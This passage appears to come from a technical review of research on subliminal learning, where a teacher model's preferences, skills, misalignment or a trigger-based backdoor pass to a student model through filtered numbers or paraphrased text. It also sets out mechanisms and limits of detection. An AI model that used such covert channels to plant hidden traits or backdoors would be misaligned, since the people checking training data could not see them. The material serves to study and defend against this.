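| Cat | 9.5 | 39.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
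| Eagle | 4.7 | 22.8 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 5.6 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 10.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 20.8 | 12.9 | 18.8 | 97.9 |

For cats and owls, the preference vanished when the test used a different system prompt from the one in training. Students named cats in 39% of answers with the "Qwen" prompt but in 1% with the "ChatGPT" prompt. Using the same prompt in training and testing didn't always transfer the preference. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, the preference for wolves rose to 98%, but the preference for cats nearly disappeared.

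The eagle and wolf figures are harder to interpret, because the paper gives only one starting rate per animal and a system prompt alone can change the answer. When the test included the ChatGPT prompt, students of wolf teachers named wolves in 15% to 20% of answers across a wide range of LoRA ranks. Telling Qwen that it is ChatGPT may be enough to make it name wolves more often, in which case the 18.8% would be weak evidence of subliminal learning.

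Other prompt changes had equally uneven effects. Replacing the name and maker in the Qwen prompt with Claude and Anthropic, in both training and testing, raised the wolf figure to 66% and lowered the cat figure to 0.7%. Nief and colleagues conclude that prompts with a name like this generally work better than those without one. One clear exception is a nonsense passage that began with a ceiling fan turning on Tuesdays, which produced 40% for eagles, compared with 23% for the Qwen prompt.

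Whether the prompt is present matters more than where it appears. The researchers trained students with the Qwen sentence as a system prompt, then tested them with it at the start of the user's message instead. Students of owl teachers named owls in 46% of answers.

A developer who tests a student under one system prompt could therefore miss a preference that appears under another. Prompts may also explain some differences between models, because each model family has its own chat format. Van der Weijden and colleagues mention the format as one possible reason Ministral did not respond.

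### Strong for dolphins, weak for owls

Gisler and colleagues replaced number sequences with ordinary English. Like the original researchers, they used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. The teacher, told to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and the researchers removed any containing words related to the animal. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

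These students named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no favourite animal did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains were only 3.6 points for owls, 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves, and the owl result was not statistically significant. Number sequences had raised the preference for owls by 48 points, so how strongly a trait transfers may depend on the kind of data.

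(The 10,000 paraphrases came from only 1,000 sentences, and Gisler and colleagues suggest that more varied material might have had a larger effect.)

The teachers also had to faithfully paraphrase sentences that attacked their favourite animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The dolphin-loving teacher's student still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control, and the gain for eagles was 12.8 points. Frequent mentions of the animals don't explain these gains, because students of a neutral teacher were trained on similar attacks and named the animals about as often as the untrained model did.

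Some teachers may have softened the attacks slightly. A second check of thousands of accepted paraphrases, followed by manual inspection, found seven softened or reversed sentences for dolphins and two for eagles. These are too few to explain the gains unless the checks missed many more.

The intervals in this study reflect differences between the 50 test questions, not between repeated training runs. The effects for dolphins and eagles were large and appeared with both kinds of sentence. The gains of two or three points for elephants and wolves could easily disappear with new data.

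### When the student prefers something similar

All these tests measured whether the student acquired the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong checked what else changed. They chose 30 traits in each of several categories, including cities, animals and colours, and trained a separate student for each teacher. They measured how much the probability of each of the 30 possible answers changed.

If a teacher preferred emerald, its student's likelihood of answering "green" could rise more than its likelihood of answering "emerald". A student whose teacher preferred vermilion, a bright red, was about 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red" and about 500 times as likely to answer "scarlet", but only 17% more likely to answer "vermilion". These figures are relative to the control student, so they don't show how often either student gave each answer.

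Across all models and types of data, the teacher's own trait gained more than the 29 others in about 25% of cases, while some other trait gained more in 75.3%. If training changed the 30 probabilities at random, the teacher's trait would come first in only 3.3% of cases. The training data therefore carries information about the teacher's particular trait, along with a good deal about similar traits.

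A test that counts only the exact trait can miss a related one that the student learned. Nief and colleagues found that students of wolf teachers often answered "wolverine", which their search for the word "wolf" did not count. Something similar may explain some of the cases in Zurich where students named the teacher's animal less often. If a tiger teacher's numbers mostly promoted lions, the student would name tigers less often even though it had learned something from the teacher.

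Zhao and Zhong also found changes that had little to do with the teacher. Before training, Qwen's answer when asked for its favourite colour was overwhelmingly "blue". Early in training, the probability of "blue" fell for 29 of the 30 colour teachers, while the probability of most other colours rose. Differences between teachers became clearer later. These early shifts are a good reason to compare students with a control that has also trained on numbers, as Cloud and colleagues and the Zurich group both did.

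### A preference or just a topic

A student model that names owls as its favourite animal may have acquired a liking for owls, or it may only treat owls as important and so name them whenever someone asks for an animal. The usual experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the teacher model always has a liking for the animal.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) added teachers that hate the trait instead of loving it. Their system prompt was almost the same, with "hate" in place of "love" and "least favorite" in place of "favorite". The student, Qwen3-VL 8B, handles both text and images but trained only on numbers. The table shows how often students named the trait when asked what they loved or what their favourite was.

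| Trait | Teacher loves it | Teacher hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 42% | 39% |
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |

The untrained model named cats in 8% of answers, so training had led students of the cat-hating teacher to name cats as loved animals almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher did. The teacher's attitude made a very large difference for crimson. The owl result suggests the same, although the effect was small even with a loving teacher.

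When the researchers asked which animal the students hated, one of the cat-hating teacher's three students named cats in 60% of answers, and the other two almost never did. With so few students, the cat result could depend a good deal on chance differences between training runs.

The researchers also used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Students of both the cat-loving and the cat-hating teacher made the generator draw cats more often, whether the prompt asked for a loved animal or a hated one. The effect was weaker for students of the cat-hating teacher. When the prompt asked for a loved animal, they raised the share of cat pictures by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for students of the cat-loving teacher. Students of colour-loving teachers hardly changed the colours in the pictures.

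Amjith and colleagues conclude that students of the cat-hating teacher mainly acquire the concept of cats, but an analysis in their appendix complicates this. They looked for the words that best matched the changes in each student's weights. For all 19 students of teachers that hated owls, cats or crimson, the best match was "disgusting". It was not the best match for any of the students in the comparison, 30 whose teachers loved something and ten whose teachers had no preference.

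So the teacher's dislike affected even the students that said they loved cats. A likely explanation is that these students had learned about both cats and dislike, but a question about which animal they love has to be answered with an animal's name, and "cat" had become the easiest one to produce. It is unknown why the dislike showed so much more clearly in answers about crimson.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, worked backwards from training data, searching for the system prompt that would make the data as likely as possible. From the owl-loving teacher's data, their method recovered a prompt for an assistant "passionately in love with" owls. This suggests that the data carried information about both the animal and the teacher's feelings towards it. But one of the rival methods they tested recovered a prompt full of admiration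 for "Bumblebee like birds", so the enthusiasm may come partly from the kind of prompt such methods tend to write.

This doubt applies less to the misalignment experiments, because they tested whether the student gave harmful answers, not whether it named a particular thing. A student that had learned only a topic should not have become misaligned.

### Skills as well as preferences

Cloud and colleagues had tested only simple traits. Three of them later worked on *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a student can also acquire a skill. In each of two set-ups, the researchers trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then had it answer everyday instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. Students trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27% accuracy to 44% in one set-up and 60% in the other. Both teachers scored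 above 95%. A control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 27%.

They also taught a teacher an arbitrary numerical rule that no model could have seen before. Transfer was weaker and depended on a change to the usual method. When students were trained on the teacher's text alone, they learned the correct answer format but did no better than always guessing the average.

These results are hard to explain as a topic becoming more prominent. No system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried came close to the students' performance on either task, and the best one raised the letter-counting score only to 30%. They describe their findings as an existence proof, since the amount of transfer varied with the set-up and no student matched its teacher. They say they don't know why transfer is strong in some experiments and weak in others.

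## How subliminal learning works, and whether it crosses between models

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that subliminal learning should happen, but they could not explain how a list of numbers transmits a preference for owls. An explanation also has to account for why some traits don't transfer, and why transfer mostly fails when the teacher and student are different models.

### A theorem about one small step

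Training changes a model's weights in small steps, called gradient steps, each in the direction that reduces its errors fastest. The theorem concerns a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. The teacher's weights change slightly as it acquires a trait, and the student then takes one small gradient step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on inputs about any subject. According to Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the theorem establishes that this step either moves the student towards the teacher or is at right angles to the teacher's change.

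Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to shrink the squared difference, its step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. How far that step goes along Δ depends on

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is a squared length and so can't be negative.

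Suppose a model has two weights and one output, whose gradient with respect to the weights is J = (2, 1), and training changes the teacher's weights by (1, 0). The teacher's output rises by 2, and the student's weights move in the direction of 2 × (2, 1) = (4, 2), which is mostly the teacher's direction. If the teacher's change had been (1, −2), its output would have stayed the same and the student would have learned nothing. The calculation doesn't involve the trait, but it does depend on the shared starting weights, because a student with different weights would have a different J.

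The theorem does not fully match the experiments with numbers. It gives the direction of the student's step but not its size, so a real effect could be too small to notice. It covers a teacher whose weights have changed, as the misaligned teacher's had, but the owl-loving teacher had only a system prompt. It also covers a single step on the teacher's raw outputs, while the students in the experiments took many steps on filtered text.

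The idea works well in a small network. Madl repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the teacher learned to recognise digits. The student trained only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits. It could then recognise digits well above chance. The cosine similarity between the student's first step and the teacher's total change predicted the amount of transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

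In language models, the student's first training step is a poor guide to what it eventually learns. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a known steering vector and let the student learn a single vector, starting from zero. The student's first step had low similarity to the teacher's vector. After many steps, a student trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. A student that saw only the numbers the teacher had picked did much worse, even with tens of thousands of sequences.

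Chen and colleagues attribute this to the number task's uneven response to different components of the vector. If the task responds a hundred times as strongly to one component as to another, a teacher's vector of (1, 1) produces a first step along (1, 0.01), which has a similarity of only 0.71 to the teacher's vector. Later steps fill in the weak component, but they also amplify the random error from training on one chosen number instead of all the probabilities. More data reduces this error. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect some movement towards the teacher, but it can't predict whether a student will name owls.

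### Numbers tied to animals

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed a more concrete mechanism, token entanglement. A language model chooses each token by comparing its final activations with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but each vector has only a few thousand entries, so the vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Anything that makes "owl" more likely may therefore also make a number such as 087 more likely. On this account, the owl-loving teacher writes 087 a little too often, and a student that learns to do the same becomes more likely to answer "owl".

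The first test involved no training. When the researchers told Qwen2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning had worked for seven in the original experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins and failed for bulls, dogs and lions. Each animal's entangled numbers also appeared more often in its own training data than in the data for other animals.

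Zur and colleagues then prevented the teacher from choosing improbable tokens, which should exclude many entangled ones. The success rate of subliminal learning fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that entangled tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

A reader of their post raised a stronger objection, pointing out that transfer fell drastically when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each response, which leaves every number's frequency the same. If frequent use of 087 were enough, the order should hardly matter. Another reader questioned the argument about limited dimensions. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't by itself create strong links between particular tokens.

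Schrodi and colleagues tested the entanglement explanation in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in those tests, student models still acquired the trait when their training data contained only tokens that were not entangled with it, which means entanglement isn't necessary.

Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to a small number of divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would continue differently. After "285, 574", for example, an owl-loving teacher might continue with 384 and a cat-loving one with 391, although both would produce the same token at most other positions. This fits the rearrangement result better, because a choice that depends on the preceding numbers no longer carries the signal when the order changes.

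Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but they don't explain why learning to write 384 in the right place should make a model like owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier work and proposes studying how a training step on one input changes a model's outputs on other inputs.

### What "entangled" can mean

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) pointed out that a link between an animal and a number can mean at least four things, and measured each in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using 18 animals. In the last row, 0 means no control and 1 means full control.

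| What "entangled" means | Measure | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loving the animal favours the number, and loving the number favours the animal | Correlation between the two effects | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| The stored vectors for the animal and number are similar | Correlation of similarity with the number's effect on the answer | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| The answer can be read from the activations | Correlation with the final answer, averaged over depth | 0.26 | 0.27 |
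| The activations control the answer | Control halfway through the layers | 0.04 | 0.77 |

To measure how much a model's activations control its answer, Velmurugan copied activations from one number prompt into another and checked which prompt the answer followed. Activations copied halfway through the layers largely determined the larger model's answer but had almost no influence on the smaller model's. The similarity of the stored vectors, which was central to Zur and colleagues' explanation, was only weakly related to the model's answers and mattered less in the larger model.

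Velmurugan found no positive association in two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into separate digits, when scoring each number as a whole. A simpler method, averaging the score over the digits, produced a positive association, but only because it mixed numbers of different lengths. None of these models were trained on a teacher's numbers, so the results weaken the explanation for the prompting experiment but are less informative about subliminal learning itself.

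Madl has better evidence, from a different experiment, that vocabulary vectors can carry a trait. Madl trained students to match a teacher's outputs but excluded one target word from the training objective. The students' probability of producing that word still rose to 0.40 on average. In one model, putting the word's stored vector at right angles to those of its closest neighbours almost eliminated the effect, but random edits of the same size did not.

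The same kind of test had a different result for sycophancy, which transferred at about 63% of the teacher's strength, mostly through the model's inner layers. Blocking the neighbouring words didn't stop it. Madl concludes that the route depends on the trait and the set-up. If so, a single experiment can't establish how subliminal learning works in general.

### A steering vector that passes from teacher to student

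Blank and colleagues, whose work MATS supported, tried to explain how the student picks up the teacher's trait. They propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns nearly the same vector from the teacher's numbers.

A vector that gives a model a preference for cats will also have side effects that depend on arbitrary details of that model's weights. For example, it might make 384 slightly more likely than 391 after certain numbers. Filtering the data the model generates removes any mention of cats but leaves these side effects. A student model with the same weights can imitate them by shifting its activations along the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

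The researchers defined two vectors, both averages over many requests x for numbers:

v_teacher = average of [a₀(trait prompt, x) − a₀(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [a₁(neutral prompt, x) − a₀(neutral prompt, x)]

Here a₀ is the original model's activation and a₁ is the trained student's, both measured at the marker that opens the model's reply. The teacher vector is the shift that the trait prompt causes, and the student vector is the shift that training causes with no trait prompt.

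Suppose the original model's average activation is (1, 3) with a neutral prompt and (4, 3) with the cat prompt, and the student's is (3, 4) with a neutral prompt. Subtracting (1, 3) from each of the other two gives a teacher vector of (3, 0) and a student vector of (2, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.89. In the real experiments, the similarity rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

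Similar directions could still be unrelated to the student's behaviour, so the researchers ran four tests on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Remove the teacher vector while the prompted teacher writes the numbers | Nearly all of the trait's transfer disappears |
| Add the teacher vector instead of using the trait prompt | The numbers still transfer the trait |
| Add the student vector to the original model | The model shows the trait significantly more often |
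| Undo the student's shift along the student vector | Over half of the trait behaviour disappears |

For the last test, let u be the student vector shrunk to length one. The researchers replaced the student's activation x with

x′ = x − (u·x)u + (u·x₀)u,

where x₀ is the original model's activation. If u is (1, 0), x is (5, 2) and x₀ is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). Directional ablation would have given (0, 2), a value along u that the original model might never produce. This replacement cancels only what training changed along the vector.

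The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. Blank and colleagues built teacher vectors for 16 animals and used them to steer the original model. In Qwen, how often steering produced an animal correlated at 0.752 with how often the trained student named it. The four animals that steering never produced (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) also failed to transfer. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked but training for two passes through the data did not. After ten passes, the student named peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

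### How much one vector explains

The abstract calls subliminal learning "primarily mediated by a single steering vector". The results support this for the main experiments, but less strongly than the wording suggests. If undoing the shift removes a little over half of the behaviour, nearly half may remain. Adding the student vector to Qwen also did not reproduce the full preference for cats. Blank and colleagues acknowledge both shortfalls and don't claim a complete explanation, though the paper's title is unqualified.

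The remainder may come from the same mechanism. In Qwen, the researchers took the vector from layer 10 and undid the shift along it in every layer, which would miss part of the signal if it points in a different direction in later layers.

A correlation of 0.752 accounts for about 57% of the variation between animals. Some of that could have another cause. For instance, a model might name certain animals so readily that both steering and training easily produce them. The researchers report similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, which makes a quirk of Qwen less likely but doesn't rule out the other explanation.

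A bigger concern is that the main Qwen experiments used two passes through the data, while the original procedure used ten. When Blank and colleagues used ten, they found "less salient results". The single-vector explanation is therefore best supported for a shorter version of the experiment, and only for students trained with LoRA, since it is disputed whether full fine-tuning transfers traits at all.

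Other results make the general idea more plausible. The researchers steered teachers with random vectors, which don't correspond to any trait, and students trained on the resulting numbers learned those vectors too. The students' behaviour shifted towards a recognisable trait only when the teacher's vector had a clear meaning. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a pirate prompt introduced itself as a rum-swilling captain, which is hard to explain as one animal's name becoming more likely.

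Amjith and colleagues provide some independent support. They found that a constant part of the student's change accounted for much of the shift in how their models represented images. The single-vector account of out-of-context reasoning is similar, but it isn't independent evidence because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both papers.

### Data that contain a trait the student doesn't learn

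A vector that fails to steer the model can't explain whether the trait was missing from the numbers or the student failed to pick it up. Hu and colleagues could separate these possibilities with their search for the teacher's prompt, which relies on a simple fact about prediction. If a model with prompt s tries to predict the teacher's responses, its average error is

H + KL(teacher ‖ model with prompt s),

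where H is the randomness in the teacher's own responses and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. H is the same for every prompt. KL is zero when s is the teacher's actual prompt, so in theory no other prompt predicts the data better. Filtering and a limited number of samples make this only approximately true in practice.

Hu and colleagues learned a set of numbers that worked as a prompt, then had the model put it into words and kept the wording that best predicted the data. On Qwen's number sequences for four animals, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The model chose the teacher's animal in 88% of answers with these prompts, compared with 98% with the teacher's actual prompt and 4% with no prompt.

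The method also recovered the trait when students barely learned it. Two Llama 3 models showed very little subliminal learning after standard training, but the search still found prompts that named the animal, so the number sequences evidently contained the preference.

The researchers then changed the students' training to make it more like acquiring a new system prompt. In one version they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's prompt, and in another they trained only the vectors that represent input tokens. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in the Llama models. Training the output vectors instead had no comparable effect, which is further evidence against explaining subliminal learning only by links in the output vocabulary.

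This makes it less likely that a model such as Ministral, which barely responded in the Zurich experiments, is immune. It also suggests that the steering-vector account is limited, because a single vector may describe what a student usually learns under standard LoRA training but not everything it could learn from the data.

### Students with a different base model

If the signal consists of side effects of one model's weights, a different model shouldn't be able to use it. Blank and colleagues tested this by checking whether a steering vector helps a model to predict a teacher's text. They measured

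(L₀ − Lᵥ) / L₀,

where L₀ is the prediction error without steering and Lᵥ is the error with it. If steering lowers the error from 2.0 to 1.9, the result is 0.05, and a negative result means that the vector made prediction worse.

Across ten traits, each model's vectors most reliably helped it predict text that the same model had generated. When OLMo predicted Qwen's numbers, its vectors for the same traits increased the error. Vectors did help between the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B. The researchers trained no student models for this comparison, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

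*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the same pattern by treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes the numbers. A student needs the same network to recover the trait from those numbers, and small edits to the data prevent this. This explanation fits the rearrangement result but is harder to reconcile with Zhao and Zhong's finding that an emerald-loving teacher's numbers can promote "green", since a random network would not be expected to keep similar traits together.

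However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer between different base models in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, as Schrodi and colleagues had. The effect is strongest when the models match. Madl's excluded-word effect also didn't require shared starting weights, because different language models develop similar vocabulary vectors.

### Transfer through ordinary text

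The best-known exception comes from a project that began at LASR Labs. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that ordinary text carried preferences between several model families, which they call phantom transfer. They also report a much weaker effect from teachers with a steering vector than from teachers with a prompt.

Transfer between models at first seemed to contradict the claim that teacher and student must share an origin. But readers of the team's first post suspected a different mechanism, because some of the text still hinted at the preference. Feng and colleagues report that two later analyses, by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues, attributed the transfer to faint traces of meaning in the data. They add that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data, and that their own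 results fit this explanation.

It is arguably still the same phenomenon. In both cases, many examples each shift the student slightly in one direction, and the shifts add up to a preference that no single example expresses. Some of the LASR Labs students also came to favour something closely related to the teacher's preference rather than the preference itself, much as students in Zhao and Zhong's experiments did after training on numbers.

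The difference is what connects the data to the trait. Any model that has learned English can link a turn of phrase to a country, but only models with much the same weights link a slight preference for 384 over 391 to owls. Only the link between phrase and country should therefore transfer easily between model families, and the experiments mostly show this. Phantom transfer does little to refute the original claim about number sequences, but it does show that the claim doesn't extend to all data that looks harmless to a reader.

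The distinction affects how developers could check their data. They can use a model from another family to look for traces of meaning, though it may miss some. Such a model is unlikely to detect a pattern that depends on the teacher's weights. Finding that pattern would require a method such as Hu and colleagues' search, run on a model that shares those weights.

Some experiments could involve both routes. Gisler and colleagues' student models learned to favour dolphins from ordinary English paraphrases. Because the teacher and student were the same model, either faint meaning in the paraphrases or model-specific side effects could have carried the preference. Blank and colleagues also used matching models, and found that a single vector largely explained a similar effect in Llama. Training a student from a different model family on the same paraphrases would help to separate the two routes.

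## Whether subliminal learning depends on low-rank fine-tuning

When Cloud and colleagues tested subliminal learning on open-weight models, they trained the students with LoRA at rank 8. In June 2026, two groups reported that students trained with full fine-tuning did not pick up the teacher's trait at all. Later experiments with other learning rates and more data contradicted most of these findings. The question matters because if subliminal learning happened only with LoRA, developers could avoid it by updating all of a model's weights, and the effect would be evidence about LoRA more than about language models in general.

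### A rise and fall with rank

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* makes the stronger claim in its title. Nief and colleagues trained students at LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning, mostly using Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. For each animal, they generated six datasets of 10,000 number sequences. The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen students named the teacher's animal.

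| LoRA rank | Cat | Eagle | Owl | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 22.8 | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 21.1 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 35.3 | 21.4 | 46.3 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 71.9 | 13.5 | 37.1 |
| 256 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 2.1 | 22.0 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 10.3 |

Each preference generally rose with rank and then fell, though the peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 128 for eagles. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preferences. Results for favourite trees and bands were noisier, with some exceptions to the pattern.

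Part of this supported the original finding, because the preference for eagles had seemed to transfer poorly only at the rank that Cloud and colleagues used. But Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect was "a fragile artifact of LoRA hyperparameters and finetuning context", where "context" means the prompts discussed earlier.

### Full fine-tuning and the optimizer

Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They added that subliminal learning also requires training the student with an adaptive optimizer.

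An optimizer is the rule that sets how far each weight moves in a gradient step. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. If two weights have gradients of 100 and 1, SGD moves the first 100 times as far. Adam, the usual adaptive optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, so the two weights move about the same distance.

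Students trained with SGD learned to predict the numbers about as well as those trained with Adam, but they did not acquire the trait. Blank and colleagues traced this to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which seemed to obscure a weak signal towards the trait. When they froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and trained the rest with SGD at a single learning rate, the students acquired the trait.

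This is good evidence about why SGD struggles, but it doesn't show that SGD must always fail. Nief and colleagues reported that SGD worked about as well as AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Blank and colleagues mention a report of success with SGD that they could not replicate, and acknowledge having no principled explanation for why adaptive scaling should be necessary.

### One learning rate for every rank

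The rise and fall with rank occurred because Nief and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every rank, even though the best learning rate depends on the rank.

LoRA changes a weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are the two thin matrices, r is the rank and α is a multiplier that the researcher chooses. Both Nief and colleagues and Feng and colleagues set α equal to r, so the update is simply BA, which is a sum of r pieces. Adam moves each number in B and A by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the rank. Suppose each piece shifts an output by 0.001 in the same direction. One piece then shifts it by 0.001, while 64 pieces shift it by 0.064. This is probably why low ranks need a higher learning rate to change the model by the same amount.

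Feng and colleagues first reproduced the rise and fall in the preference for cats using the same learning rate at every rank, with three training runs per rank. They then tried several learning rates at each rank and kept the one that transferred the preference most strongly, excluding any that made the student's answers incoherent. With these rates, the preference was strongest at the lowest ranks and weakened steadily as the rank increased.

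They found the same decline for cats, owls, dogs and dolphins when they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 25,800 examples. When a teacher that loved cats wrote the numbers, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of answers and a fully fine-tuned student in 3%. With this amount of data, full fine-tuning transferred little at any learning rate they tried, so the learning rate explains why low ranks had looked weak but not why full fine-tuning had failed.

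Cloud and colleagues had found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer in this model, but with tuning it transferred at rank 1 in both of Feng and colleagues' training runs. Preferences for frogs and rabbits also transferred strongly, though only within a narrow range of learning rates and with one run each. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

The frog and rabbit results are hard to reconcile with the steering-vector account, because Blank and colleagues had reported that for both animals the vector didn't steer the model and the trait didn't transfer. If the new result holds up, a student can learn a trait even when its vector fails to steer the original model.

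### Half a million examples

The amount of data made the largest difference to full fine-tuning. With 10,000 examples, students at ranks 32 and above barely acquired the preference for cats. With 500,000, students at every rank that Feng and colleagues tested acquired it strongly, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. In a similar experiment with 250,000 examples of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls, the measured preference for owls was between 92% and 100% at ranks from 2 to 256. Full fine-tuning reached 86% with a million examples, and it transmitted a preference for dogs only with that many.

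More data also means more training steps, so the researchers tested whether extra steps alone would be enough. They trained students on the same 10,000 examples 40 times, or about 6,000 steps. The students soon memorized the sequences and stopped getting better at predicting new ones. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but at the higher ranks it stayed below what two passes through 25,800 examples had produced in roughly 800 steps, so new examples evidently have an effect that repeating old ones doesn't.

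The same distinction may explain the disagreement over SGD. At rank 8, SGD transferred the preference from 100,000 different examples, but not from 10,000 examples repeated for the same 4,500 steps. It also needed a learning rate of 3, 15,000 times the rate for AdamW. Blank and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples, so their failure with SGD is consistent with this result. The success Nief and colleagues reported with SGD is harder to explain this way, because their standard datasets were also that size.

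### Why constraints might help a hidden trait

Regularization limits how freely a model can fit its training examples, usually to stop it from memorizing them. Feng and colleagues set out to test whether regularization would suppress subliminal learning and found that it had the opposite effect.

In their explanation, a student can match the teacher's numbers either by memorizing individual sequences or by making one broad change, such as developing a stronger preference for cats, that shifts many of its number choices toward the teacher's at once. A low rank leaves less room for memorizing. New examples also make memorizing harder because each adds more to store, while the broad change stays the same size. Repeated examples add nothing new to store. Transfer should therefore be stronger at low ranks and with more varied data, and repetition should help little.

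It also predicts that any other constraint should help a high-rank student, and this is the best test because it leaves the rank and the data unchanged. Feng and colleagues added an L2 penalty, which shrinks every number θ in B and A slightly after each step:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η at 0.0002 and λ at 100, each number loses 2% of its size per step, and only changes that training keeps reinforcing survive. They also tried an L1 penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount and sets the smallest numbers to zero.

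With 10,000 examples, a rank-128 student without a penalty never named cats. It named them in 78% of answers with the L2 penalty and 80% with the L1 penalty. A rank-8 student without a penalty named them in 62%. By one measure, the L2 penalty also reduced the number of directions the update effectively used from about 37 to 1.4. A high-rank student can therefore still acquire the trait if something else limits how much of that rank it uses.

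Two related methods of passing on a hidden preference gave broadly similar results. In phantom transfer, where the teacher writes ordinary text, LoRA students at every rank acquired the preference more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. Logit-linear selection instead takes pairs of better and worse answers from an existing collection, keeping those where a prompt about loving owls would make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Students trained on these pairs mentioned owls more often when a stronger penalty kept them close to the original model, although the strongest penalty reversed some or all of the gain.

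The account fits full fine-tuning less well. In phantom transfer, an L2 penalty raised a rank-256 student's preference for Catholicism from 26% to 52%, but raised a fully fine-tuned student's only from 14% to 21%. The fully fine-tuned student that learned a preference for owls from a million examples had an update spread over about 1,900 directions, by the same measure of concentration. Feng and colleagues accept that a concentrated update isn't necessary for transfer. Without an independent measure of how simple a change is, it is hard to tell whether the owl student found a simple solution.

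The best rank is sometimes higher than 1. Feng and colleagues expected more complex traits to need higher ranks, and repeated two experiments by Dubiński and colleagues to check. In one, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8, less well at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all under full fine-tuning. In the other, the skill of counting letters transferred about equally at ranks 1 to 128, while fully fine-tuned students gained about half as much. The backdoor result agrees with the prediction, but each experiment used a single teacher that had itself learned through LoRA. The best rank for the student may therefore reflect the teacher's rank rather than the complexity of the trait.

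### Choosing the learning rate

Feng and colleagues chose each learning rate using the outcome they wanted to measure. They did this for every rank, so it doesn't obviously favour low ranks, but picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the results for all of them. A developer who didn't know about the hidden trait would instead pick the rate that produced the model best at predicting examples set aside from the training data.

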